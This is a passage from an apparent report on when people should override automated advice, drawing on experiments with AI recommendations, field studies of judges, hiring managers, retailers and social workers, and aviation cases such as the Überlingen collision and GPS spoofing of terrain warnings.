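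Telling people to check does not seem to be enough. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) reports another experiment with the vehicle task, in which a message told participants whose trust was inappropriate to take their time and check the display carefully. The message did not make their use of the advice more accurate, but the fuller display did. Skitka's instruction to verify everything had also failed. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes earlier work in which cues that appeared only when people trusted a system too much or too little improved the joint performance of person and machine, so it is too early to dismiss well-timed prompts.

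The fuller display helped partly because students could compare it with the map, which the program's mistake did not affect. The doctor's screen offers no such comparison, because the alert and the record both show 188. A note that a technician typed the value by hand would help, because she would know where an error could have entered and that she could check the value against the analyser's printout. The vehicle experiment did not test this kind of information about where a value came from.

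### Whether the sources agree

A display can also point to a possible bad input by splitting a recommendation into parts that rest on different data. If the parts conflict, one of the sources may be wrong. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested this with 240 people with experience buying or evaluating used cars. Each participant judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high, using photographs, specifications such as age and mileage, and an AI's recommendation. Three car experts supplied the correct answers, which the participants never learned.

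The AI, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, assessed each car once from the photographs, once from the specifications and once from both together. Every participant saw the combined recommendation, which was right for 75% of the cars. Half of them also saw the two partial assessments, and half of each group received short written explanations.

| What participants saw | Correct decisions | Right recommendations overridden | Wrong recommendations overridden |
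|---|---|---|---|
| Combined recommendation only | 61.8% | 32% | 44% |
| Combined recommendation and partial assessments | 63.1% | 28% | 36% |
| Combined recommendation with an explanation | 63.9% | 28% | 40% |
| Combined recommendation and partial assessments, all with explanations | 66.9% | 23% | 35% |

All four groups would have done better by following every recommendation. Across the experiment, participants overrode right recommendations in 20.8% of trials and wrong ones in 9.7%. Since 75% of recommendations were right, participants overrode about 28% of the right ones (20.8/75) and about 39% of the wrong ones (9.7/25), which made them about 1.4 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. With two possible answers and three right recommendations for every wrong one, overriding improves accuracy only if that ratio is above 3. The students in the vehicle task reached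 a ratio of about 8 with the fuller display, which is why they did better than their program.

The extra information mainly made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. With the fullest display, people overrode right advice about ten percentage points less often than with the simplest, and wrong advice about eight points less often. Accuracy rose because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. The overall gain from explanations was statistically significant only on a one-sided test, and the gain from partial assessments was not significant.

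Showing participants the partial assessments changed their decisions only when the assessments agreed. In those cases, participants followed more of the right recommendations (80.0%, up from 70.8%) but overrode fewer of the wrong ones (25.0%, down from 37.5%). When the assessments disagreed, showing them made almost no difference. Participants followed 69.4% of right recommendations with the assessments and 68.8% without them, and overrode 46.7% of wrong ones with them and 46.2% without.

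Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that the combined recommendation was right 75% of the time whether or not the partial assessments agreed. This allowed them to isolate the effect of seeing agreement, but in practice agreement is usually a sign that a recommendation is more likely to be right. Suppose two sources each choose correctly between two answers 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 64% of cases and both are wrong in 4%, so when they agree they are right about 94% of the time, and it makes sense to follow them more readily. Participants may have brought this habit to the experiment, and they could not discover that it did not work there because they never learned the correct answers.

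The habit is dangerous when the sources share a fault, as the two frozen sensors on Flight 1829 did. GPT-5.1 produced both partial assessments, so they could be based on the same mistaken assumptions even though they used different data.

It is less clear why disagreement had no effect. The screen did not explain what a conflict meant, and the explanation of each partial assessment covered only its own data. The assessments based on photographs also tended to rate prices as reasonable, so participants may not have thought a conflict meant much. Participants overrode more wrong advice about the cars on which the assessments disagreed, even when they could not see the disagreement. This suggests those cars aroused more suspicion anyway, but the evidence is weak because there were only eight wrong recommendations of each kind.

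The airline crews who saw conflicting weather displays did respond to the conflict, but mainly by relying on the onboard radar, which they trusted more. They had reasons to prefer one instrument, whereas the car buyers had no way to learn whether the photographs or the specifications were more reliable.

Mishra and colleagues propose showing partial assessments only when they conflict, and explaining what the conflict means for the system's reliability. The kidney program could show nothing when the values match, but warn the doctor when creatinine has doubled and urea has not changed. They have not tested this design. As with abstention, the doctor could mistake the lack of a warning for an all-clear if the urea result is missing.

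## Do overrides gain more than they lose?

Mishra and colleagues could count car buyers' mistaken overrides because experts had supplied the right answers in advance. In real workplaces, an override usually prevents anyone from seeing what would have happened without it. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail against a program's advice, nobody learns whether the defendant would have committed a crime if released. Field studies of overrides therefore have to estimate the missing outcome, and their conclusions are only as reliable as those estimates.

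### Judges and hiring managers

An American bail judge decides whether a defendant goes home or stays in jail until trial. In one large mid-Atlantic city, judges make this decision from a report that includes a program's recommendation, based on facts such as the defendant's age, past convictions and pending charges. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 of these cases, which 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The law allowed the judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested again. They overrode 18% of the recommendations, detaining 12% of the defendants whom the program recommended releasing and releasing 54% of those whom it recommended detaining.

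Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the program at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of her defendants, they estimated how much misconduct would have occurred if she had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Comparing only the amount of misconduct would be unfair to lenient judges, because when a judge releases more people, more of them can commit misconduct, even if she assesses each defendant well.

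Some of those low-scoring defendants were in jail, so no one knew how they would have behaved if released. Angelova and colleagues estimated this by relying on the court's practice of assigning cases to judges almost at random, so that all the judges saw similar defendants. If one judge had released everyone with a score below some limit, the misconduct rate among those defendants would have been a good estimate for every other judge's defendants with such scores. Where no judge had released them all, the researchers plotted the misconduct rate among each judge's released defendants against that judge's release rate, fitted a straight line and extended it to a release rate of 100%.

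On average, the rate of misconduct (missing a court date or being arrested again) was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, higher under the judges than it would have been under the program at the same release rates. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the program, and 69% did worse than if they had released the same share of defendants at random. Among the defendants the judges released, the misconduct rate was 15.9%, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everyone had been released. Since the judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9% of the people they detained would have committed misconduct. That 9% is very rough, because a small error in the 14.7% would change it a lot, but it suggests that the judges often detained the wrong people.

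The other 10% of judges did better than the program. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so their advantage probably came from facts that the program did not use. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the others gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on pretrial release.

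A judge's performance in the first half of her cases predicted her performance in the second half, so the differences were not just luck. But it would be hard for the city to reserve overrides for its best judges. Years of experience, gender and political affiliation did not predict which judges were best, and the estimates for individual judges were mostly too imprecise to identify them. The one useful predictor was a past career in law enforcement. Judges with that background were less likely to be in the better group.

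The method's main weakness is the extended line. When the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and, beyond that point, assumed the best case for the judges, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the program. The claim about random release is less certain because the 69% estimate has a standard error of 14 percentage points.

Public pressure did not noticeably improve the judges' use of the program. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang report that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, but misconduct rates hardly changed. This fits McLaughlin and Spiess's model, in which people follow a program partly to avoid blame.

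Employers also rarely learn how the people they turned away would have done. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that recruited for simple service work like data entry or answering calls. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could hire anyone. The median worker left after 99 days, including several weeks of paid training, so the firms badly wanted people who would stay. Workers hired after a firm introduced the test stayed about 25% longer than those hired before it, which suggests the ratings contained useful information.

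Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception each time a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one was not hired. They divided the number of exceptions by the largest number possible for that group of applicants. Suppose three green (higher-rated) and two yellow (lower-rated) applicants compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. The manager has chosen the yellow applicant over two greens, which makes two exceptions. Hiring both yellows over all three greens would have made six, so the exception rate is one third. The average rate in the data was 22%.

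Among 445 managers, an exception rate one standard deviation higher went with workers staying in the job for about 6% less time, even when the researchers compared managers at the same location with similar applicants. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, more exceptions should have gone with longer stays.

This result is about managers and does not show that any particular exception was a mistake. A more direct test uses applicants whom a manager passed over but the firm later hired. Passed-over greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, but this estimate is imprecise. Compared with reds hired as exceptions, passed-over yellows stayed about 12% longer and passed-over greens about 14% longer.

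A more serious problem is that the data did not include job offers. A manager who hired a yellow applicant because every green had declined would appear to have overridden the test. If good applicants often turn down unpleasant workplaces, and workers soon leave those workplaces, exceptions would look harmful even if managers chose well. Hoffman and colleagues found the same pattern in groups with at least as many greens as jobs, where this explanation is less likely. They also checked whether managers were accepting shorter stays in exchange for more productive workers. Output per hour, recorded for about a quarter of workers, was no higher under managers who made more exceptions.

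### Forecasts and stock

The comparison is much easier in sales forecasting, because companies can keep both the computer's original forecast and the planner's changed version, then check them against actual sales. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues used such records from supply-chain companies in *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (2009). They found that large changes tended to improve the forecasts, while small ones often made them worse. Lowering a forecast helped more than raising it, and increases were more often in the wrong direction, which suggests that planners were too optimistic.

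The size of a change limits how much it can help. If a program forecasts sales of 100 units and the company sells 120, raising the forecast to 130 would have halved the error, while raising it to 102 would have removed only a tenth of it. Planners probably also have weaker reasons for small changes. A planner who cuts a forecast in half may have heard that a major customer is leaving, which resembles one of Meehl's broken legs, while one who adds 2% may just feel that the number looks low.

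Actual sales are an imperfect standard, though, because forecasts can affect them. If a company makes only 100 units because it expects to sell 100, it will sell no more than that even if customers want 120, and the low forecast will look exactly right. An optimistic forecast can also lead the company to stock and promote more of a product, which can raise sales toward the forecast.

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, avoided most of these difficulties by deciding at random which overrides took effect. They worked with an American retailer of replacement car parts whose program forecast demand for each part in each store and flagged poor sellers for removal. The buyers who chose the stock rejected more than half of the program's recommendations. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace,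 How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), the trial lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products. Some stores kept the parts that the buyers wanted to keep, while other stores, chosen at random, removed them.

The stores that honoured the overrides were 5.77% less profitable. But for new parts, the buyers' overrides raised profits by more than 23%. The program did better with established and declining parts, which made up the vast majority of the range.

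Kesavan and Kushwaha's explanation is that a new part has no sales history for the program to learn from, but buyers can ask other people about demand. While a car is under warranty, its owner gets parts from a dealership, which buys them from the manufacturer. The manufacturer's staff therefore find out early which parts are in demand, and the buyers told the researchers that they often exchanged such news with suppliers. The trial did not test this explanation directly, because it did not record which overrides relied on a supplier's tip. It does provide strong evidence that the same buyers could do worse than the program in most cases and much better in a recognisable minority.

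### When reviewers decide what was right

Hospitals usually cannot block doctors' overrides at random, so researchers ask experts to read the patient's record and judge whether each override was appropriate. In the Seoul emergency department study described earlier, reviewers approved 96% of the overrides they could judge, but reviewers in the earlier-described study of kidney-related drug alerts for outpatients approved only 29%.

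Nearly all the Seoul alerts were inappropriate, so the high share of appropriate overrides there does not mean that the doctors had better judgement. This share depends heavily on the quality of the alerts, and it leaves out the alerts that doctors followed. If a hospital removed its most pointless alerts, the share would probably fall, because doctors would have fewer easy ones to dismiss.

Expert review is weaker when inputs are bad because reviewers mostly see what is in the record. Suppose the doctor with the mistyped creatinine value looks at her patient, doubts the number and keeps the full dose. If she doesn't write down why, reviewers who later read "188" will conclude that she ignored a sound warning. Such reviews can therefore count correct overrides as mistakes when the doctor knew more than the record contained.

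Angelova and colleagues summarise two lines of work that compare doctors' decisions with estimates of how much patients benefit from treatment. Both concern written medical guidelines, not automated alerts. In 2021, Abaluck and colleagues found that most departures from the guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, were not justified by measurable differences in how patients respond to treatment, and that many doctors' departures were no better than random. However, Finkelstein and colleagues reported in 2022 that doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other patients to follow medication guidelines. They may know when an exception is worth making, but this pattern alone does not show that the exceptions improve their health.

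### A trial in child protection

The most encouraging field evidence comes from a county in Colorado, which used a risk score similar to the one in Allegheny County. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial that ran there from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday to decide which reported families to investigate. For about half of the households, chosen at random, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child, based on the child's chance of entering foster care within two years. The score was hidden for the other households, even if someone reported the family again.

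The teams investigated about the same share of families with and without the score, but they chose different families. Children whose teams could see the score went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. Grimon and Mills also combined six types of hospital visit associated with abuse or neglect into one index, which was 0.05 standard deviations lower in the group with scores. That difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). Hospital visits are an imperfect measure of abuse, since children have accidents and some abuse never brings a child to hospital.

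The workers did not achieve this by following the score, since they investigated no more high-scoring children than the teams without scores did. The program worked mainly from the family's history and never received the new allegation, so the workers always had important information that it lacked. A child with no history could get a low score even if the caller described clear sexual abuse, which state law requires the county to investigate. A long history could also produce a high score when the new report described nothing that the law counts as abuse or neglect.

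Notes from the team meetings suggest that teams that saw the score talked more about matters such as who lived in the home and what had changed since earlier reports. Grimon and Mills think the score helped by saving teams the work of piecing together the family's history, which left more attention for the current allegation. The benefits were greatest for complicated reports, including those the workers said they were unsure about.

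The trial compared teams that had a score with teams that had none. It had no group in which the program decided alone, because that would have been illegal and impractical, so the evidence that workers' departures from the score were useful comes from a separate estimate. Grimon and Mills calculated limits on how well the program could have done by itself and tested whether a rule requiring investigation above a certain score would have helped. They concluded that people with the score would probably do better than either alternative. This is plausible given what the workers knew, but less certain than the randomised finding that access to the score protected children.

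### What the pooled experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well an AI system did alone, and how well the two did together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone.

People can fall short in this demanding comparison and still do better with AI than without it. In Bartlett and McCarley's experiments with coloured dots, participants did better with the aid than without it, but worse than the aid would have done alone. The first difference matters most when deciding whether to give doctors a program, and the second when deciding whether to let them override it.

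Results also varied widely around the average. Combinations of people and AI did better at creating content, such as text or images, than at making decisions, which most overrides involve. They tended to beat both the person and the AI alone when the person was better at the task, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is probably because people who are good at a task are also good at recognising bad advice about it. Grimon and Mills regard their result as consistent with this pattern, because their social workers had information that the program lacked and knew what the score was based on.

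When AI is more capable, it is harder for people to improve on its answers. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested more than 420 online participants and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on questions about general knowledge, long documents, facts and deception. On the 952 questions in the main comparison, the AI was right 68.9% of the time, while the participants' most common answer was right 49.9% of the time.

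The researchers then tried to choose the better answer to each question, using how confident the AI and the participants were. The best method was right 69.3% of the time, 0.4 percentage points better than the AI alone, and the study was far too small to distinguish that gain from chance. On 8.9% of the questions the participants were right and the AI was wrong, so always choosing the better answer would have raised accuracy to about 78%. But the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, and on the deception questions its confidence gave no indication of whether it was right.

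Xu and colleagues also tested whether help from the AI made people better at catching its mistakes. For the questions where the AI was least confident, they showed participants its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Participants' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, which exceeded the AI's 37.7% by less than one question in 122.

Most of the improvement came from accepting good suggestions. The help raised participants' accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had answered correctly and by 5.3 points on questions it had got wrong, though the smaller gain could easily have been due to chance. Participants tended to stick with the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right. The study had too few questions to rule out a worthwhile gain when the AI is wrong, but it gives little reason to expect one from this kind of help.

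Another kind of help split each question into smaller ones and passed the hardest to people. It raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but did not improve the detection of deception. In a conversation about gardening, for example, the AI produced smaller questions about gardening but none about whether the speaker was behaving suspiciously. A person can therefore check every answer behind a recommendation and still miss an error that none of the questions covered.

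The participants were not experts, and specialists might have caught more of GPT-5-mini's mistakes. It is also a small model, and a stronger one would probably have made fewer. The participants and the model had the same information, so the study did not test what happens when a person knows that the AI's data are false.

### Gains inside a negative average

Overrides can raise accuracy on bad inputs even when they lower it overall. The hypothetical doctor who wrongly suspected a fifth of the good inputs became slightly less accurate overall, but her accuracy on the bad inputs rose from 50% to 68%. If researchers reported only overall accuracy, her overrides would look useless.

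The overall figure also depends on how common bad inputs are. If nothing else about this doctor changes, her overrides break even when one input in seven is bad. With bad inputs in 20% of cases, they would raise accuracy by 1.2 percentage points. In an experiment where every input is sound and the program is the better judge, doubting the data can only do harm. Vaccaro and colleagues did not sort their 106 experiments by input quality, so their average does not measure what operators add when inputs are bad.

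An average can also give too little weight to rare disasters. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca) describes programs that set prices automatically by tracking competitors. One priced a textbook at $23 million. In another case, thousands of products went on sale for a penny each, costing some small sellers up to £100,000. Almost anyone who saw these prices would have overridden them, and preventing one such loss could offset the losses from many small mistaken overrides.

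None of this justifies letting people override whenever they like. If operators can't tell bad inputs from good ones, their overrides will produce the average result, including its losses. The argument for overrides depends on finding a group of cases where operators do better than the system, and few studies have identified one.

The car-parts trial isolated unreliable inputs most cleanly. New parts have no sales history, so some of their inputs are missing, and the random assignment shows that the buyers' overrides helped with these parts. The Allegheny study isolated false inputs, though without random assignment, and found that hotline workers often made up for scores that were too low. In Grimon and Mills's trial, the program never received the new allegation for any family, so they could not compare families for whom this gap mattered with families for whom it did not.

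The other studies divided their evidence differently. Angelova and colleagues separated good judges from poor ones. Their results show that some judges have useful private knowledge, but not in which cases they use it. Hoffman and colleagues compared managers by how often they made exceptions, so the comparison could miss a few well-founded exceptions among many poor ones. Xu and colleagues separated out the questions that the AI got wrong, but those errors came from the model, not its inputs.

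The difference matters because an organisation has to know in advance where to allow overrides. Suppose, for illustration, that new parts brought in 10% of the car-parts retailer's profit. A gain of 23% on those and a loss of 9% on the rest would reduce total profit by about 5.8%, close to the loss in the trial. Allowing overrides only for new parts would instead increase total profit by 2.3%. The retailer could apply such a rule because it knows how long each part has been on sale. A hospital can't list its mistyped creatinine values, but it may know which values a technician typed by hand. It could ask doctors to check those against the analyser, and expect them to have a stronger reason for overriding alerts based on other values.

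## Fixed rules or judgement when there are only seconds to act

A doctor who doubts a hand-typed creatinine value can ask for the analyser's printout, because her patient can usually wait a few minutes for the dose. Pilots on a collision course don't have those minutes, and can check a warning only if they would still have enough time to act before the collision.

Aviation engineers usually assume that a pilot takes five seconds to react to a collision warning and about three more to bring a level aircraft into the required descent. If the warning comes 20 seconds before the two aircraft would meet, 12 seconds remain, and the aircraft must descend for most of that time to open a safe gap.

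Organisations therefore often decide in advance by writing a rule. The people who write the rule have time to think, but they can't know which sensor or message will be wrong on the day.

### The Überlingen collision

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. It sends radio queries to nearby aircraft and uses the replies to calculate how soon each one might come too close. It first issues a *traffic advisory*, a prompt to look out for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues a *resolution advisory*, such as "climb" or "descend". When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate by radio so that one crew gets "climb" and the other "descend".

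On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were converging at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both because his colleague was resting. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) reconstructs the last minute from the flight recorders.

| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
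|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS issues a traffic advisory | TCAS issues a traffic advisory |
| 43 | The controller begins an instruction to descend quickly to 35,000 feet | |
| 36 | The pilot starts the descent, and in the same second TCAS issues "climb" | TCAS issues "descend", and the pilot obeys about two seconds later |
| 33 | A crew member points out the "climb" advisory, and the commander answers that the controller is guiding them down | |
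| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend | |
| 22 | | TCAS issues "increase descent" |
| 13 | | The crew report their TCAS descent to the controller |
| 8 | TCAS issues "increase climb", but the aircraft keeps descending | |

The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people died.

The Tupolev's crew had noticed that their two sources conflicted. Six seconds after the "climb" advisory, the pilot pulled back on the control column, and the descent stopped getting steeper. The controller then repeated his instruction, and two seconds later the pilot pushed the column forward again.

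TCAS was the better source, because the controller did not know what TCAS had advised either crew to do. He also told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was ahead on their right, when it was on their left. They could see on their display that this was wrong, but they had less than half a minute to work out what his error implied about the rest of his advice.

The BFU names the controller's late reaction and the crew's descent against the TCAS advisory as the immediate causes. It also found that the international rules on TCAS, and the manuals based on them, were incomplete and partly contradictory. Regulators had not made clear whether a crew should follow the controller or TCAS when the two conflicted, so this crew had to decide within seconds.

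### Why both crews have to obey

If the Boeing had stayed level, the controller's instruction would probably have worked. The Tupolev descended about 1,100 feet before the collision, so it would have passed that far below the Boeing. The table shows the outcome of each combination of decisions, assuming the aircraft otherwise flew as they did.

| | The Boeing obeys TCAS and descends | The Boeing stays level |
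|---|---|---|
| **The Tupolev obeys TCAS and climbs** | They pass more than 1,100 feet apart | The Tupolev passes above, by the height it has gained |
| **The Tupolev obeys the controller and descends** | They collide | They pass about 1,100 feet apart |

Either source would have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had obeyed it. They collided because each crew obeyed a different one. A crew that decides alone whether to follow an advisory therefore also determines whether the other crew's manoeuvre will work, and it has no time to consult them.

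This is a stronger argument for a rule than the general accuracy of TCAS. The Tupolev's descent made the Boeing's correct descent dangerous, whereas a doctor who overrides a kidney alert doesn't make another doctor's correct decision dangerous.

FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* attributes the differences between national rules to ambiguous wording by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards. ICAO has since settled the matter, and pilots should now follow TCAS over the controller, as the pilot-training site Code7700 explains. They may still depart from an advisory if following it would endanger the aircraft, for example by causing a stall.

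A crew can also start to follow an advisory and then abandon it. When two aircraft converged near Bern in June 2011, one crew switched from its advisory to the controller's instructions. According to a summary of the Swiss investigation that Squawk7777 (2013) posted on a pilots' forum, the aircraft came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally.

### How often pilots obey

In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) measured compliance from a year of radar data for western and central Europe. They work for EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic. They could assess the response to most of the 1,176 first resolution advisories in their data that lasted at least eight seconds.

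When responses were judged by the strict method in the industry's guidance, pilots had correctly followed only 38% of the advisories after eight seconds, and 34% of responses went in the opposite direction. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, by the pilots' and controllers' federations IFALPA and IFATCA, repeated both figures and called the trend alarming.

The second figure is misleading because the strict method uses only the aircraft's vertical speed after eight seconds. Most of the advisories were orders to level off, typically issued because the aircraft was climbing or descending fast towards its assigned height. A pilot who is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when ordered to level off needs five seconds to react and more than four to stop the climb at the expected acceleration. The aircraft is still climbing after eight seconds, so the method counts a perfect response as an opposite one.

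Michalski and Drozdowski's second method, which allows for reaction time and acceleration, is the fairer measure. IATA's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS)* recommends it to airlines. The method classed 55% of responses as correct, 31% as too weak, 9% as absent, 1% as opposite and the rest as excessive.

Even so, crews responded poorly where a manoeuvre matters most. By the second method, only two of the 38 crews flying level who received "climb" or "descend", as both crews did at Überlingen, responded fully. Another 24 made no measurable response. Airline crews followed advisories of all kinds more often than business-jet crews did (59% against 40%).

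If two crews each comply fully 55% of the time, independently of each other, both will comply fully in only about 30% of encounters where both receive an advisory. The danger is smaller than this figure suggests, because weak responses still help and in 84% of the encounters only one aircraft received an advisory.

In close encounters with a single "descend" advisory, the average vertical gap between aircraft was 393 feet when pilots followed the advisory and 250 feet when they did not respond. These averages come from five and nine encounters, respectively, so they are only rough support for the rule.

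The radar data do not show why pilots disobeyed. EUROCONTROL and IATA, the airlines' trade association, surveyed 3,800 pilots from 95 countries, who reported not following 15% of advisories. In 45% of those cases, the main reason was that they had seen the other aircraft. That can be a sound reason, since a sighting doesn't depend on TCAS, but pilots can misjudge height and distance or watch the wrong aircraft. Sightings also can't explain every case, because Michalski and Drozdowski found that pilots disobeyed at high altitudes too, where they are less likely to see the other aircraft in time.

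A crew's reason for disobeying an advisory matters because disobedience has sometimes nearly caused a collision. EUROCONTROL reviewed 90 cases in which aircraft came too close and rated seven as the most severe. In two of those seven, a crew had failed to follow an advisory and only luck prevented a collision.

### When the satellite position is false

The Tupolev's advisory was correct. The harder test for a rule comes when bad inputs make the warning itself false.

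Older terrain warning systems relied mainly on a radio altimeter, which measures the height above whatever is directly below, so they gave little notice of a steep mountain ahead. Newer ones also check the terrain ahead by comparing the aircraft's position and flight path with a stored map of the ground. According to FAA slides, this function relies on satellite navigation.

When someone spoofs the satellite signals, the receiver calculates a false position and passes it to the warning computer. If that position is near mountains, the computer may find high ground ahead of an aircraft that is really over the sea. Some systems also use the satellite signal to calculate altitude, so spoofing can make a cruising aircraft appear to be below the peaks. The computer then gives a false "pull up" warning, even though its map and calculation are sound.

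In *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, Hunt reported in April 2026 that interference affected about 900 flights a day, according to Benoit Figuet, a researcher whose company tracks such incidents. The figure includes jamming, which blocks the satellite signal, as well as spoofing, and it does not show how many crews received a false terrain warning. Finland's transport agency received 1,704 reports of interference in 2025 and 421 in the first two months of 2026, a higher monthly rate.

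Jamming is usually easier to notice than spoofing because the position disappears. EASA wrote in its 2024 bulletin that spoofing is harder to detect and that crews get no cockpit alert showing whether they are being jammed or spoofed. The effects of spoofing can also begin late and continue after the false signals stop, according to the FAA guide quoted in the RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026).

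Obeying a false warning can be dangerous too. EASA updated its bulletin in 2024 partly because crews had reacted to false "pull up" warnings. Some crews climbed steeply without coordinating with controllers, according to the training firm infowerk's *Course Updates for Performance Based Navigation & GNSS*. A cruising airliner may have another only 1,000 feet above it, so a sudden climb risks a collision.

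### What crews should do, and when they may silence the warning

The FAA's 2026 guide explains how to recognise interference with satellite navigation. The signs include clocks that jump, positions that disagree and false terrain warnings, according to AVweb's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release*. Pilots can check the satellite position against inertial equipment, which tracks the aircraft's own movements, and ground-based radio beacons. But on some aircraft the false position can cause errors in other equipment, and the FAA warns that pilots may be unable to deselect the bad signal.

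The *FAA Global Navigation Satellite System (GNSS) Interference Resource Guide* (Beauchamp) is advice, not formal policy or regulation, and may not apply to every aircraft. EASA's recommendations are not mandatory either. Their July 2026 revision adds standard phrases for pilots and controllers to use during interference, so that a crew can quickly explain why its position is in doubt (EASA, 2026).

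Under a common airline procedure, crews must climb at once when they get a "pull up" warning. They may treat it as a caution only if they are in daylight, clear of cloud, and can see for certain that no terrain threatens them. At night or in cloud, they must climb even if they suspect the satellite signal is false.

Crews can also switch off the forward-looking function once they have established that the position is false, if their aircraft's procedures allow it. A pilot told Hunt that crews sometimes have to do this to silence the alarms. On many airliners the older warnings based on the radio altimeter keep working, but they may come too late for steep ground ahead.

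Two accidents show the cost of silencing a warning system when it is right. Neither involved satellite interference.

In May 2012, a Sukhoi Superjet on a demonstration flight in Indonesia hit Mount Salak in cloud, killing all 45 people on board. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found that the first terrain warning had sounded 38 seconds before impact. The captain assumed that the warning system's map was faulty and switched the warnings off. Later simulations showed that the crew could still have avoided the mountain by starting to climb within 24 seconds of the first warning. They therefore had some time to check the captain's assumption, for example by asking the controller about the terrain, but they acted on it without checking.

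In October 2016, a Cessna operated by Hageland Aviation hit a ridge near Togiak, Alaska, killing three people. Hageland's planes legally flew low enough to set off frequent, needless terrain warnings, and its pilots routinely turned the warnings off. The US National Transportation Safety Board listed this practice as a contributing cause, along with the company's inadequate guidance on when to turn them back on.

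These accidents make the worry about spoofing more concrete. Ron Hay, president of the international pilots' federation, told Hunt that false warnings were becoming normal and might lead pilots to distrust critical systems. Hunt also quotes the FAA guide's warning that lost trust can be hard to regain and may affect how crews respond to alerts. This is the cry-wolf effect, except that a pilot may fly out of the spoofed area in an hour and still distrust warnings in an area where they are true.

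Evidence is lacking that satellite navigation interference has yet caused an accident by making a crew ignore a warning. In December 2024, an Azerbaijan Airlines crew reported "pull up" warnings and lost satellite navigation near Grozny, where fog prevented a landing. The aircraft later crashed in Kazakhstan, killing at least 38 people, but Russia's president has said Russian air-defence missiles were responsible. Interference probably contributed by preventing an earlier landing, not by making the crew ignore a warning.

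A more recent crash does not settle the question either. In May 2026, an air ambulance crashed in New Mexico, killing four people, while the US military was jamming satellite signals nearby. The crew had reported losing GPS and asked the controller for headings. *GPS Interference Testing* (U.S. Department of the Interior, 2026) states that jamming may have contributed to the crew's loss of navigation. *GAO Flags FAA Jamming, Spoofing Gaps* (Ryan, 2026) reported that investigators had not determined a cause by late September.

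### False collision alerts near Washington

TCAS calculates the distance to another aircraft from the timing of radio replies, so it does not need a satellite position. It can still receive bad inputs if something else transmits on its frequencies.

On 1 March 2025, several crews approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington received collision alerts. One crew reported an alert at about 1,200 feet and told the controller that something seemed to be diving straight at them, according to AirlineGeeks' *Cruz Reveals Cause of False Traffic Alerts*. The FAA later said there had been no conflicting traffic.

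*Secret Service, Navy Counter-Drone Technology Testing Led to Faulty Cockpit Alerts* (Shepardson, 2025) reports that the FAA and Senator Ted Cruz attributed the alerts to tests of counter-drone equipment. According to Fortune (2025), Cruz said the equipment used a frequency similar to that of TCAS and the FAA had warned against this. Flying's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts* reports that the Secret Service at first denied involvement. However, a letter from House Transportation Committee Democrats states that the FAA found the Secret Service had operated its system outside the agreed requirements.

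Some crews followed false advice, broke off their landings and went around for another approach. The rule still worked reasonably well, because a go-around is a routine manoeuvre that takes a few minutes and some fuel, while a collision near the same airport had killed 67 people a month earlier. A crew that could not tell a false alert from a true one at 1,200 feet was right to obey.

If such false alerts came every week, though, the cry-wolf effect would make the rule much harder to follow.

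### When following was the error

Abandoning a landing unnecessarily usually does little harm, but launching a missile by mistake can kill people. On the night of 22–23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base, killing both crew members.

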